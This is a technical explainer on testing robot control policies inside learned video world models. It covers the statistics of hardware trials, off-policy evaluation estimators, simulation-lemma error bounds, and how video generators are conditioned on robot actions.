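# Evaluating robot policies inside learned world models and video simulators

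## Testing a robot policy inside a learned model

A robot policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions. It takes in camera images, joint positions and usually a written instruction such as "put the red block in the bowl", and outputs movement commands many times a second. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, a network that has learned from internet data to relate images and text, and training it further on recordings of robots so that it outputs actions. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and developers have to find out which one works best.

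Researchers usually evaluate a robot policy by running each checkpoint on the robot and counting successes. Since about 2024, they have also tried running the policy in a learned model, which generates the video that the robot's cameras would have recorded, and counting successes in that video. The count from the model is useful only to the extent that it agrees with the count from the robot, and agreement can mean several things.

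### Counting successes on hardware

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) defines the evaluation problem in terms of a policy and a task. The policy π(a | o, l) gives actions a for an observation o and an instruction l. The task assigns 1 (done) or 0 (not done) to each state of the world. The tester wants to know the probability that the policy finishes in a state assigned 1, over some range of starting scenes. A rollout is one full attempt, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

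Most of the labour lies around the rollouts. A person has to watch the robot, score the attempt and put the objects back in a new starting position. A single attempt may take only a few minutes, but a thorough test of one checkpoint across many tasks takes days. Comparing OpenVLA, an openly released VLA from 2024, with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups and over 100 hours of human work, by Zhou and colleagues' account. Motors also fault after collisions, and objects fall where the arm cannot reach them. Zhou and colleagues trained models to do the resetting and scoring, and got about 500 rollouts a day out of the system with roughly three calls for human help. (Each new task still needs its own reset policy and success detector, plus the robot.)

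Physical tests are also hard to keep the same from one day to the next. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions after somebody reorganised the lab. Scoring can also be inconsistent. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down, and they disagreed about whether it had succeeded. They recommend written success criteria, matched starting scenes, and interleaved trials in which the evaluator does not know which policy is running. Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) did all of this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, with 50 rollouts per task, policy and condition. Operators rebuilt each scene by matching the live camera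 view to an overlaid picture, which made every rollout slower.

### Telling a 60% policy from a 70% one

Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, and each gets 20 attempts. The difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of √(0.6·0.4/20 + 0.7·0.3/20) = 0.15, which is larger than the true gap of 0.10. The worse policy will have the higher observed rate about one time in five.

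How many attempts would be enough? Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, gives a standard formula for a paired test, in which both policies attempt each of N starting scenes:

N ≈ (1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

Δ is the gap between the policies' success rates, and d is the share of scenes in which exactly one policy succeeds. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For success rates of 60% and 70%, Δ is 0.10. If the policies' outcomes are independent, d = 0.6·0.3 + 0.4·0.7 = 0.46 and N is about 360. Comparing one pair of checkpoints on one task then takes about 720 rollouts, or 36 hours of supervised robot time at three minutes per rollout. If the policies tend to fail in the same scenes, and their outcomes differ in only a quarter of scenes, N falls to about 194.

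Current practice falls far short of this. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 VLA papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. An observed success rate of 70% over 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of roughly 48% to 86%. The Toyota team warned that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

Better statistical methods can somewhat reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. Sequential tests stop once there is enough evidence, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that one such test needs up to 32% fewer trials. But in simulations for *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), even good sequential tests limited to 100 trials had little power to detect differences in success rate under 20 percentage points, because yes-or-no outcomes vary so much. Arkhangelskiy gets more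 information by also recording how long each success takes. Comparing full distributions of completion times distinguished the policies in two of three closely matched pairs, with 25 to 30 rollouts per object.

Inside a learned model, by contrast, 360 rollouts take computing time but no operator, which is most of the attraction. However, extra rollouts reduce only the sampling noise. If the model is wrong about what happens when a gripper touches a mug, ten thousand rollouts will give a precise but inaccurate result.

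### Physics simulators and learned models

Researchers could already test policies without a robot by using a physics simulator, which computes motion from explicit equations. The difficulty is that, for manipulation, someone has to specify each object's shape, material, mass, centre of mass and surface friction, and make the simulated arm respond to commands as the real one does. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, replayed recorded actions in their simulator, SIMPLER, and adjusted the controller's stiffness and damping until the simulated gripper followed the recorded path. They also pasted real backgrounds behind the simulated objects and copied textures from photographs, because the policies had been trained on real camera images. They assumed that the scene only had to be realistic enough for better policies to score above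 worse ones, not an exact replica.

Even so, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that matching the visuals can take months of expert work. Cloth and liquids also remain hard to simulate well.

An action-conditioned world model takes recent camera images and a sequence of robot actions and generates the images that should come next. It learns whatever it captures about contact from recorded video, not from a list of objects or friction coefficients, so a new test scene can require as little as a photograph. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) argue for pooling data because there are many tasks and policies but only one physical world, so a single model could in principle test any policy on any task. In practice, a finite set of recordings covers some parts of the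 world densely and others not at all. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) also report in their survey, *Robotic Video World Models*, that video models still make objects appear, vanish or deform in physically impossible ways.

A physics simulator stores the coordinates of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether the block is in the bowl. Generated video contains only pixels, so a person, a vision-language model or a purpose-trained detector has to judge the outcome.

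### One rollout, step by step

The Gemini Robotics Team's set-up is a convenient template. It has a two-armed robot with four cameras, a policy that outputs one second of movement at a time, and rollouts that last eight seconds. In the example of the red block and the bowl, suppose the policy is about to miss its grasp.

1. The tester supplies one real frame from each camera, together with the instruction. These are the last real images in the rollout.
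2. The policy outputs an action chunk, a short run of commands (50 of them, for one second). The commands lower the gripper, close it and start to lift. The aim is two centimetres off, so the fingers should close beside the block.
3. The world model takes the images and the chunk and generates the video that follows. If the model is right, the video has an empty gripper rising and the block still on the table.
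4. The newest generated frame goes back to the policy, which outputs the next chunk. A good policy responds to the empty gripper by reaching again. A poor one travels on to the bowl with nothing in its fingers.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the time limit.
6. The judge looks at the video and answers one question: did the block end up in the bowl?

Now suppose that in step 3 the model wrongly shows the block stuck to the fingers. The policy receives an image of a successful grasp, carries the block to the bowl and lets go, and the judge records a success. The policy and the judge both worked correctly, but one second of incorrect video changed every later action and the verdict.

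This is called closed-loop evaluation because the policy chooses each new chunk of actions from what the model has just generated. Many policies also need joint readings, which video does not contain, so *PiL-World* (2026) updates those alongside the images. Some policies use only part of each chunk. The Toyota team's policy, for example, predicts 16 steps and carries out eight before planning again. In *ProWorld* (2026), one set of tasks took about 25 exchanges between policy and model, while most tasks in another set took more than 80. Each exchange can introduce an error that persists in later ones.

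Each rollout is scored as a success or a failure, and the predicted success rate is the average over many rollouts. These start from different first frames, and often several start from the same frame, because the policy and the world model may both involve chance. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran 17 tasks from ten starting frames each, with three rollouts per frame, for a total of 510 rollouts for each policy in each world model. A vision-language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether each rollout succeeded.

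### Replaying recorded actions

Open-loop replay is a different, easier test that papers sometimes also call policy evaluation. The world model receives the first frame of a real run and the actions the robot took, and only has to predict what those actions caused. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares the two procedures, which differ in whether the policy receives the world model's predictions.

Replaying recorded actions can hide a model error that would have changed a live policy's behaviour. In another version of the missed-grasp example, the recorded robot misses, reopens its gripper and succeeds on the second try. If the model wrongly attaches the block to the gripper on the first try, the replayed actions still make the gripper open, reach down and close again. The rollout may well end with the block in the bowl, as the real attempt did.

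One advantage of replay is that the generated video can be compared with a real one. Quevedo and colleagues measured the squared pixel error between the two, scoring the robot arm and the objects separately to locate mistakes. In closed-loop rollouts, the policy can act differently in the model than it did on the robot. When it does, the two videos show different events, and only the success rates can be compared.

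Replay is of limited use for judging a new checkpoint because it requires that checkpoint's actions, which can only be collected by first running it in the real world or a physics simulator. *Hydra-0* (2026), for example, reports agreement between real-valued outcomes in a physics simulator and generated ones, but it uses replay, so the policy never acts on a generated image. Such agreement shows that the model can follow given actions, but not whether its predictions would stay realistic if a policy acted on them for 80 rounds. Over that many rounds, small errors can accumulate until control breaks down, as the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes.

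### Measuring agreement

To check a learned evaluator, researchers run the same policies in a reference environment (the real robot or sometimes a physics simulator) and compare the two sets of success rates. Here Rᵢ is policy i's success rate in the reference environment, Sᵢ is the rate the evaluator predicts, and R̄ and S̄ are their averages. Researchers commonly use four measures for this comparison.

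- **Pearson correlation** is r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²). It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever that line's slope or height.
- **Spearman rank correlation** is the same calculation on the policies' ranks, so only the order counts.
- **Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV)** comes from Li and colleagues. For each pair of policies, the violation is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the prediction puts the pair in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Take the largest violation for each policy, then average over policies. A score of 0 is best.
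- **Mean absolute error** is the average of |Sᵢ − Rᵢ|, the plain distance between predicted and real rates.

The table applies all four to three policies and two imaginary world models.

| | Real | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Policy B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Pearson r | | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Spearman | | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MMRV | | 0.067 | 0 |
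| Mean absolute error | | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Model 1 gets one pair wrong, ranking C above B although B's real rate is 0.10 higher. The largest violation is therefore 0 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.10 for C, and MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.067. If C's real rate were 0.10 instead of 0.50, the same swap would be a much worse mistake, and MMRV would rise to 0.33 while Spearman stayed at 0.50. Li and colleagues designed MMRV this way because swapping two nearly equal policies may reflect only noise in the real trials. However, if all the policies' real rates lie within ten percentage points of one another, MMRV cannot exceed 0.10 even if the predicted order is fully reversed, so a low value means little unless the spread of real rates is also reported. Pearson's r is also unreliable when the spread is narrow, because small chance differences in the real rates can then change it substantially.

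How researchers group the results also matters. *H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, too few for stable rank statistics, so it computes correlations over all 16 method–task pairs together. This is reasonable, but a pooled correlation also rises when an evaluator correctly predicts which tasks are easier, which doesn't help in choosing between two policies on the same task. Averaging can also hide errors. If a model scores a policy 20 points too high at opening drawers and 20 points too low at closing them, its average error is zero. To avoid this, *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) takes the absolute gap within each task before averaging.

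Model 2 ranks the policies perfectly but badly underestimates all their success rates. Its predictions are half the real rate minus 0.10. Because that relationship is a straight line, three of the four measures are perfect, even though a policy that succeeds 80% of the time is predicted to succeed only 30% of the time. Real evaluators show milder versions of this error. The Gemini Robotics Team found a strong correlation across eight policy versions, but the predicted success rates were below the real ones. This error is harmless when choosing which checkpoint to keep. Deciding whether a policy is reliable enough to deploy, however, depends on the absolute success rate, which neither r nor MMRV measures.

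## Estimating a policy's success from logged data

Running a policy inside a learned model is one way to do off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a policy would do from data that other policies collected. This is an older problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies from rewards. It arises when trying out a bad policy is expensive or dangerous. For example, a hospital may have years of records from one treatment rule and want to know how patients would have fared under another. Some estimators fit a model of the environment to such records. Video evaluators developed from these estimators and have the same faults.

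### Reweighting logged attempts

The most direct estimator needs no model at all. Suppose an old policy π₀ produced n logged attempts of H steps each, and attempt i earned a final reward Rᵢ of 1 (success) or 0 (failure). Importance sampling estimates the new policy π₁'s success rate as a weighted average:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where w = [π₁(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π₁(a_H|s_H)/π₀(a_H|s_H)]

Here s is the state of the world and a is the action. An attempt counts for more if π₁ would have been more likely than π₀ to take the same actions. The physics cancels out because the world responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The estimate is right on average as long as π₀ sometimes takes every action that π₁ might take. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) lists this condition among its standard assumptions.

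Multiplying the ratios over many steps makes the estimate very noisy. Suppose there are two actions, and π₀ picks each half the time while π₁ picks the first 66% of the time. The ratio at each step is then 1.32 or 0.68. It averages 1, and its square averages 1.1024. A robot that takes 50 commands a second goes through 100 steps in two seconds. Over 100 independent steps, the weight still averages 1, but its square averages 1.1024¹⁰⁰, or about 17,100. At least half of the attempts get a weight of 0.005 or less, while a few get very large ones. Even if every logged attempt succeeded, so that the estimate was just the average weight, it would take about 1.7 million attempts to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

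Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n reduces the variance but adds some bias. For example, with a single logged attempt the weights cancel, and the formula returns the old policy's score. Robot data adds another difficulty because when a person steers an arm by hand, there is no record of the probability of each movement.

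### Fitted values and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product by training a network Q̂(s, a) to predict the eventual reward if the robot takes action a in state s and π₁ chooses every action after that. The training target at each logged step is the reward at that step plus the network's prediction for the next state. The resulting estimate has low variance, but each new policy needs a new network, and Jiang and Li stress that the bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

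A doubly robust estimator uses the fitted values as a first guess and the logs to correct it. Jiang and Li work backwards from the end of each attempt:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · (r_t + V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the actions π₁ would choose, ρ_t is the probability ratio for step t alone, and r_t is the reward at that step. If Q̂ is accurate, the bracketed term is small, so a large ratio adds less error. Even if Q̂ is inaccurate, the estimate is still right on average, provided the action probabilities are known and Q̂ comes from separate data. On mountain car, a standard toy problem with 100 steps, this estimator had a lower error than importance sampling for all four policies that Jiang and Li tested.

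Even a perfect Q̂ does not remove the variance caused by chance in the world itself. Jiang and Li proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no unbiased estimator can remove it, and their lower bound still contains the squared product of ratios. Thomas and Brunskill therefore accepted some bias. Their estimator, MAGIC, blends a model's prediction with a doubly robust estimate to minimise the expected squared error. Methods that correct a video model's scores with a few hardware trials also combine model predictions with real data.

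*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao et al., 2019) proposes a metric for robotics that needs neither importance sampling nor a model of the environment. It applies to policies with a learned value function, which most VLAs trained by imitation lack.

### Rolling the policy out in a fitted model

The model-based estimator first fits a model p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. Training maximizes the likelihood of the logged transitions. The tester then runs the policy in closed loop with the model for H steps, starting from a state in the data, and adds up the rewards. The estimate is the average total reward over many rollouts.

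Evaluating a policy in a learned world model requires no action probabilities, and the same model can be used for every policy. Extra rollouts cannot remove the model's error, which compounds as the policy acts on the model's output.

How much can small errors add up to? Let P be the real dynamics under the tested policy and P̂ the model's. Let μ_t and μ̂_t be the distributions of states that the policy reaches after t steps in reality and in the model. Total variation, the usual distance between two distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Both rollouts start from the same distribution, and at each step

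μ̂_{t+1} − μ_{t+1} = μ̂_t(P̂ − P) + (μ̂_t − μ_t)P

The first term is the new error at this step. Its size is at most ε_t, the model's one-step total-variation error averaged over the states the policy has reached in the model. The second term is the old error carried forward, and it cannot grow, because applying the same dynamics to two distributions never moves them further apart. So the distance increases by at most ε_t per step. With a final reward between 0 and 1, the expected rewards differ by no more than the distance between the final distributions:

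|predicted success − real success| ≤ min(1, ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H)

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives this bound for a constant error per step and adds a term for the judge's mistakes. Even an error of 0.002 per step can add up to 0.6 over 300 steps, so a predicted success rate of 80% would be compatible with a real one of 20%.

Results of this type are called simulation lemmas, after one in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). That lemma covers fully observed worlds with finitely many states, and it requires the model's transition probabilities to be close to the true ones for every state and action.

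### Why the worst case can be loose

The sum is loose partly because it counts each step's error as if every rollout were still correct, although some have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the overlap between the two distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so after 300 steps with ε = 0.002 the overlap is at least 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, and the success rates can differ by at most 0.45. They also construct a pair of environments that reaches their bound on value error exactly, so no tighter bound holds in general.

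The rest of the slack depends on what the errors are about. In lecture notes for a University of Washington course, Jamieson gives the lemma as an exact identity. For a reward that arrives only at the end, it amounts to

predicted success − real success = Σ_t E[V(model's next state) − V(real next state)]

where V is the policy's real chance of success from a state, and the average runs over the states it reaches in the model. A wrong prediction matters only if it changes the chance of success. If the model puts a block three millimetres too far left and the policy would grasp it anyway, the term is zero. Errors in opposite directions also cancel.

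Total variation is a very strict distance for video. If a model predicts a single image with certainty and the real image is slightly darker, the error is 1, the maximum. The bound is then useless from the first frame, even though the policy may not react to the brightness at all.

But the worst case is also easy to reach. Suppose a policy misses half its grasps and never recovers, and the model shows 40% of those misses as successful grasps. If every grasped block ends up in the bowl, the model predicts 70% success, while the real rate is 50%. If the model makes no other mistakes, its error averaged over 300 steps is below 0.0007, but the errors sum to 0.2, which equals the error in the success rate.

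### States that the logs do not cover

These formulas use errors averaged over the states that the tested policy reaches. Developers usually measure a model's error on held-out logged data, so their average is over the states that the old policies reached. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma, which bounds the value error by the model's error on the logged distribution plus a term for how far the tested policy diverges from the one that collected the data.

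The second term can dominate. Imagine logs in which nearly all grasps come from above, and the gripper touches an object from the side in only one step in 1,000. A model that is completely wrong about side contact, and perfect otherwise, has an average error of 0.001 on the logs. If a new policy spends a tenth of its steps in side contact, the model's average error on those steps and the rest combined is 0.1, and over 300 steps the bound guarantees nothing. The error is 100 times larger because the new policy visits side contact 100 times as often as the logs do. Model-based estimates therefore suffer from the same mismatch that ruins importance sampling, but the problem is harder to see because the estimate may be stable even when it is wrong.

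Kearns and Singh's algorithm treats unfamiliar states conservatively. It counts a state as known only after trying every action there many times, and its model sends any transition out of the known states to a zero-reward state that the policy can never leave. Apart from estimation error in the known states, a policy's true return is therefore at least as high as its return in the model. Some later methods for training policies inside a model likewise penalise uncertain predictions. By default, a video model has no such zero-reward state and generates a continuation for whatever action it receives.

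Some researchers have built models to address this mismatch. The position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists PCM, which conditions its predictions on the policy under test, and GALILEO, which is designed to correct for how the old policy chose actions.

### The 2021 benchmarks

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) compared six families of these estimators in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, using simulated control tasks that ranged from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body. Each task came with a fixed dataset and 10 to 96 policies of varying quality. Fu and colleagues measured each policy's true value by running it for at least 1,000 episodes. They scored the estimates on absolute error, rank correlation with the true values, and regret, which is how much worse the policy chosen using the estimates is than the best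 one available.

The benchmark has two halves that differ in how well the data covers the policies. In the first, the data came from agents still in training and included both successes and failures, and the policies under test were trained on that same data. In the second, the data came from sources such as random exploration, human demonstrations and a single expert, and the policies were mostly trained separately. Rank correlation was 0.69 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. No method came close to perfect on any measure, and none was reliably robust to a change of dataset. Using a video model trained only on one laboratory's demonstrations to score another laboratory's policy is closer to the second half, while scoring a checkpoint trained to imitate the same demonstrations as the video model is closer to the first.

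The best model-based results came from *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Zhang, Paine and colleagues, 2021). A standard feedforward model predicts all the numbers in the next state at once, with independent uncertainty for each. Suppose a gripper either lifts a block, which holds its fingers apart, or misses the block and closes fully while the block stays on the table. Sampling each number independently can produce closed fingers and a rising block. An autoregressive model predicts the numbers one at a time, each conditioned on those before it, so it can keep the positions of the fingers and the block consistent.

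Zhang and colleagues trained 48 versions of each type of model and, for each type, chose the version that assigned the highest probability to held-out transitions. The table gives rank correlations between estimated and true policy values on the nine tasks in the well-covered half of the benchmark. The last two columns show the tasks in which an arm inserts an object.

| Estimator | Median, nine tasks | Insert ball | Insert peg |
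|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.42 | −0.47 |
| Feedforward model | 0.64 | 0.06 | −0.56 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (better version) | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.48 |
| Autoregressive model | 0.90 | −0.33 | 0.47 |

The overall median of 0.90 is impressive, and it came from changing how the model represents uncertainty, without extra data. But on the two arm tasks, which are the closest to what robot evaluators do, the autoregressive model ranked policies fairly well on one and backwards on the other. Fu and colleagues observed that when it did badly, it gave all the policies similar values. Fitted Q-evaluation instead failed by greatly overrating poor policies. On the poorly covered half, importance sampling and doubly robust estimates ranked policies better than one of the two versions of fitted Q-evaluation, so the ordering in the table does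 not hold for every kind of data.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a model's accuracy on held-out transitions predicts how accurately it estimates policy values. Across 96 models on each of four tasks, the models with the best held-out scores generally gave accurate estimates. Among weaker models, the held-out score was a poor guide to the accuracy of the estimates. The finding for the best models comes from data with good coverage, so it may not hold when coverage is poor.

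### One physical world

All of these policies received exact states, lists of between 4 and 111 numbers. A robot policy receives images. Quevedo and colleagues, whose evaluator is now called WorldGym, restated robot evaluation as off-policy evaluation under these conditions. The true state s is hidden, and the policy sees only camera images o. The reward is 1 or 0 at the end, for a written goal g. The value to estimate is the expected final reward, and the estimator is

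ρ̂(π) = E[R̂(o₀, …, o_H; g)], with actions a ~ π(o, g) and new images o′ ~ T̂(o, a)

This is the model-based estimator with the video model as T̂ and the judge as R̂, except that T̂ takes a sequence of past images. One image may not show how an object is moving or what is behind the gripper.

Quevedo and colleagues concede that for a single task, estimating values directly may be easier than learning a dynamics model, whose errors compound. But they argue that all tasks share the same physical world, so one dynamics model can learn from all the data.

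This is a good argument for pooling data. A cup tips over in much the same way whether the robot was told to pour or to tidy up, whereas a value estimate for pouring is of little use for tidying. But the pooled model may still be inaccurate for a given policy, because masses, friction and motor responses vary between scenes even though the physical laws are the same, and images often do not reveal these properties. The same command also moves different robots differently. Quevedo and colleagues trained their model on data from nine robots whose action formats they could unify. They added rollouts of OpenVLA in a physics simulator so that they could later evaluate a policy whose behaviour the model had seen.

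The model underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. It still ranked the policies correctly in the tests, but this bias can cause an unfamiliar policy to rank above a slightly better familiar one. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) raises the same concern about evaluators tuned on familiar checkpoints.

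*GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven world models over more than 324,000 rollouts and found that their reliability depended on the mix of training data, how they represented actions, and their memory. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reran WorldGym's test in five world models and noted that the same policy can take different actions in each because each generates different images. The policy can therefore reach different states in two models of the same physical world, and the models' errors in those states differ too.

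## How a video model turns robot actions into a rollout

Most world models for testing robot policies began as general video generators. Developers take a network that can already turn a caption into a video and retrain it so that robot commands determine what happens next. The models differ in how they receive the commands, how many camera views they generate and how much of the past they can use. These differences affect which policies a model can test and how long a rollout can last.

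### From noise to video

Nearly all of these models use latent diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. *RoboWorld*, *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) and *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) use a version with particularly simple mathematics.

1. An autoencoder, a network that has learned to shrink images and restore them, compresses a training video into a much smaller array of numbers, z₀.
2. The training program mixes in random noise ε, giving z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε. At t = 0 the video is clean, and at t = 1 only noise is left.
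3. A transformer receives z_t, the value of t, the opening frame and the robot's actions. It learns to predict v = ε − z₀, the difference between the noise and the clean video.
4. To generate a new video, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step towards a clean video: z_{t−Δ} = z_t − Δ·v.
5. At t = 0, the autoencoder turns the result back into frames.

If the prediction of v were exact, a single step would be enough, because ε − (ε − z₀) = z₀. But pure noise contains no information about which video to generate, so training on squared error pushes the first prediction towards the average of all plausible videos. In the example of the policy that is about to miss a red block, if the model cannot predict whether the fingers will catch it, the average looks something like a faint block in the gripper and another on the table. Later steps start from a partly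 formed video, so they can settle on one outcome. Each step runs the whole network, so a model that needs 50 steps is much slower than one that needs four.

The opening frame has to stay fixed, or the video would immediately drift from the test scene. Cosmos-Predict2.5, the generator that Wu and Gao retrained, overwrites the first frame with the real image at every step, so it generates only the frames that follow.

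### Captions and commands

The caption "Put the red block in the bowl" describes a result, so a video generator that follows it well will show the block in the bowl whatever the policy does. Early systems nevertheless relied on text. Wu and Gao place UniSim (2023) among the models that learn from robot scenes and use text to guide the action. IRASim (2024) took the arm's trajectory as its input instead. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) adopted IRASim's method of pairing each action with its own video frame.

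Adding an action input to a video model requires few new components. Guo and colleagues started from Stable Video Diffusion, a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters, and added one small network to read the actions. They then fine-tuned the model for two to three days on 16 H100 GPUs, using DROID, a public collection of 95,599 recordings of one type of robot arm in 564 scenes. About 19,000 of the recordings show failures.

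Starting from a general-purpose video model helps simulate objects that are missing from the robot data. The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on robot recordings and found that it could still simulate scenes with new objects edited into them.

Some world models also take the written instruction as input. The instruction can indicate what a successful attempt would look like, which is a risk when most of the training videos show successes. In *RoboWorld*, only the policy receives the instruction, and the world model uses past images and the robot's state and actions.

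### Raw action vectors

The most direct input is the list of numbers that the policy outputs, such as how far to move the gripper along each axis, how far to rotate it and how wide to open it. WorldGym (Quevedo et al.) compared this with writing the numbers as text and passing them through a language model, since text-to-video generators already accept language embeddings. The comparison used a simple gridworld in which each action sets the horizontal and vertical speed of every block. With one block, embeddings from the small language model TinyLlama reproduced the true video perfectly. With three blocks, the embeddings lost precision in longer rollouts, while the raw numbers still gave accurate videos. WorldGym therefore uses raw numbers. This toy test is good evidence against the TinyLlama embeddings, but it does not rule out every way of turning actions into tokens.

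The same list of action numbers could be a change in gripper position on one arm and a set of joint speeds on another, so *RoboWorld* converts actions into gripper positions before giving them to the world model. The DROID policies that it tests output joint speeds. The program adds these up to get joint angles, then uses the angles to calculate where the gripper would be. This lets any policy for the same arm use the same world model.

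The conversion assumes that the arm goes where the policy sends it. Suppose a policy pushes the gripper down onto the table. A real arm stops, but the calculated gripper carries on through the surface, and the policy receives joint readings that no real robot would produce. *GE-Sim 2.0* treats commands as a noisy substitute for the arm's real motion. It adds a second, smaller network that estimates seven joint angles and the gripper opening for each arm, using the video model's internal features. If the video shows the gripper stopping at the table, the estimated joint angles can reflect that. (If the video is wrong, they will probably be wrong too.)

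The model must also infer from a list of numbers where the gripper should appear in each image, which depends on the camera's position. Guo and colleagues convert the actions to arm positions and attach each position to its corresponding frame. Their model could distinguish movements that differed by a few centimetres. When they removed this frame-by-frame link, image quality in ten-second rollouts fell, equivalent to squared pixel error rising by about 70% in the fixed camera's view and more than doubling in the wrist camera's.

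### The policy's internal representation

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Policy2Vec, which uses the numbers inside the policy just before it produces an action, rather than the policy's output. A small layer resizes these numbers, called latent actions, and adds them to the embedding of the instruction. The combined signal guides Wan 2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained the layer and lightly adjusted the generator using 1,400 real robot recordings.

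Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that a policy's internal numbers are more informative than its commands, which can be small, ambiguous changes in joint position. Using the internal numbers also means the developer does not need to work out the robot's action format. In their tests, Policy2Vec predicted real performance better than two encodings that turned actions into discrete codes.

However, these latent actions are specific to one network. A policy with a different architecture has different internal numbers, and even a later checkpoint of the same policy may use them differently. Li, Zhu and colleagues collected latent actions from a pool of policies and describe the resulting world model as tailored to each policy under test. This makes the model harder to trust with a new policy. It could also learn to identify which policy the latent actions came from, and generate that policy's usual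 level of success without predicting what the movements would do. A model that receives only gripper positions has less information about which policy produced them.

Wu and Gao also class WorldEval as an open-loop method, so the policy has no chance to respond to a generated miss.

### Drawing the robot into the image

Several recent systems calculate where the robot should be and draw it in the camera's view. The model then receives the action as an image aligned with the video, so it does not have to learn how the action's numbers map to pixels.

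*GE-Sim 2.0* draws each gripper as a circle. The centre marks its position, and three coloured lines show which way it points. The fill gets lighter as the gripper opens. The circle also grows as the gripper approaches the camera:

r = r_max · clamp(1 − (d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min), 0, 1)

Here d is the distance from the camera to the gripper, and "clamp" keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without the change in size, two gripper positions along the same line of sight would look nearly identical, because the circle would appear in the same place.

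These drawings provide little information in a wrist camera's view, because the camera moves with the gripper and the circle hardly changes. GE-Sim 2.0 therefore also supplies a ray map, which uses six numbers per pixel to give the camera's position and the direction of that pixel's viewing ray. The whole map changes when the wrist moves, which helps the model tell a moving camera from a moving object.

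Veo (Robotics), the fine-tuned version of Veo 2, also takes a sequence of commanded robot poses as input. The Gemini Robotics Team shows these poses drawn over the generated video.

Gripper drawings leave out the rest of the arm, so the model has to infer whether an elbow will hit a bottle. In OSCAR, Wu and Gao draw the whole skeleton. They calculate the position of every joint from the robot's joint angles, project it into the image and connect the points with lines on a black background. To add a different robot, they change only the joint description. The same kind of drawing works for human hands, and the training data combines recordings of four types of robot with recordings of people doing tasks.

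Some systems show the arm's surface, rather than just a skeleton, using dense maps of 3D points. Wu and Gao argue that these maps can be accurate for a familiar robot but tie the motion to that robot's appearance. A skeleton has no texture, so the model has to take the arm's appearance from the opening frame.

The program must be calibrated to draw the robot in the right place. It needs a model of the robot's joints and the camera's exact position and lens properties. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a gripper one metre away, a sideways error of two centimetres in the camera's position shifts the drawing by 600 × 0.02/1 = 12 pixels, which may be enough to turn a miss into a grasp. OSCAR also trains only on clips from static cameras, which leaves out wrist views.

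Drawings specify where the robot should be, but the model still has to predict what happens to the objects. A video can therefore show the arm almost exactly where it should be but still show a block moving incorrectly.

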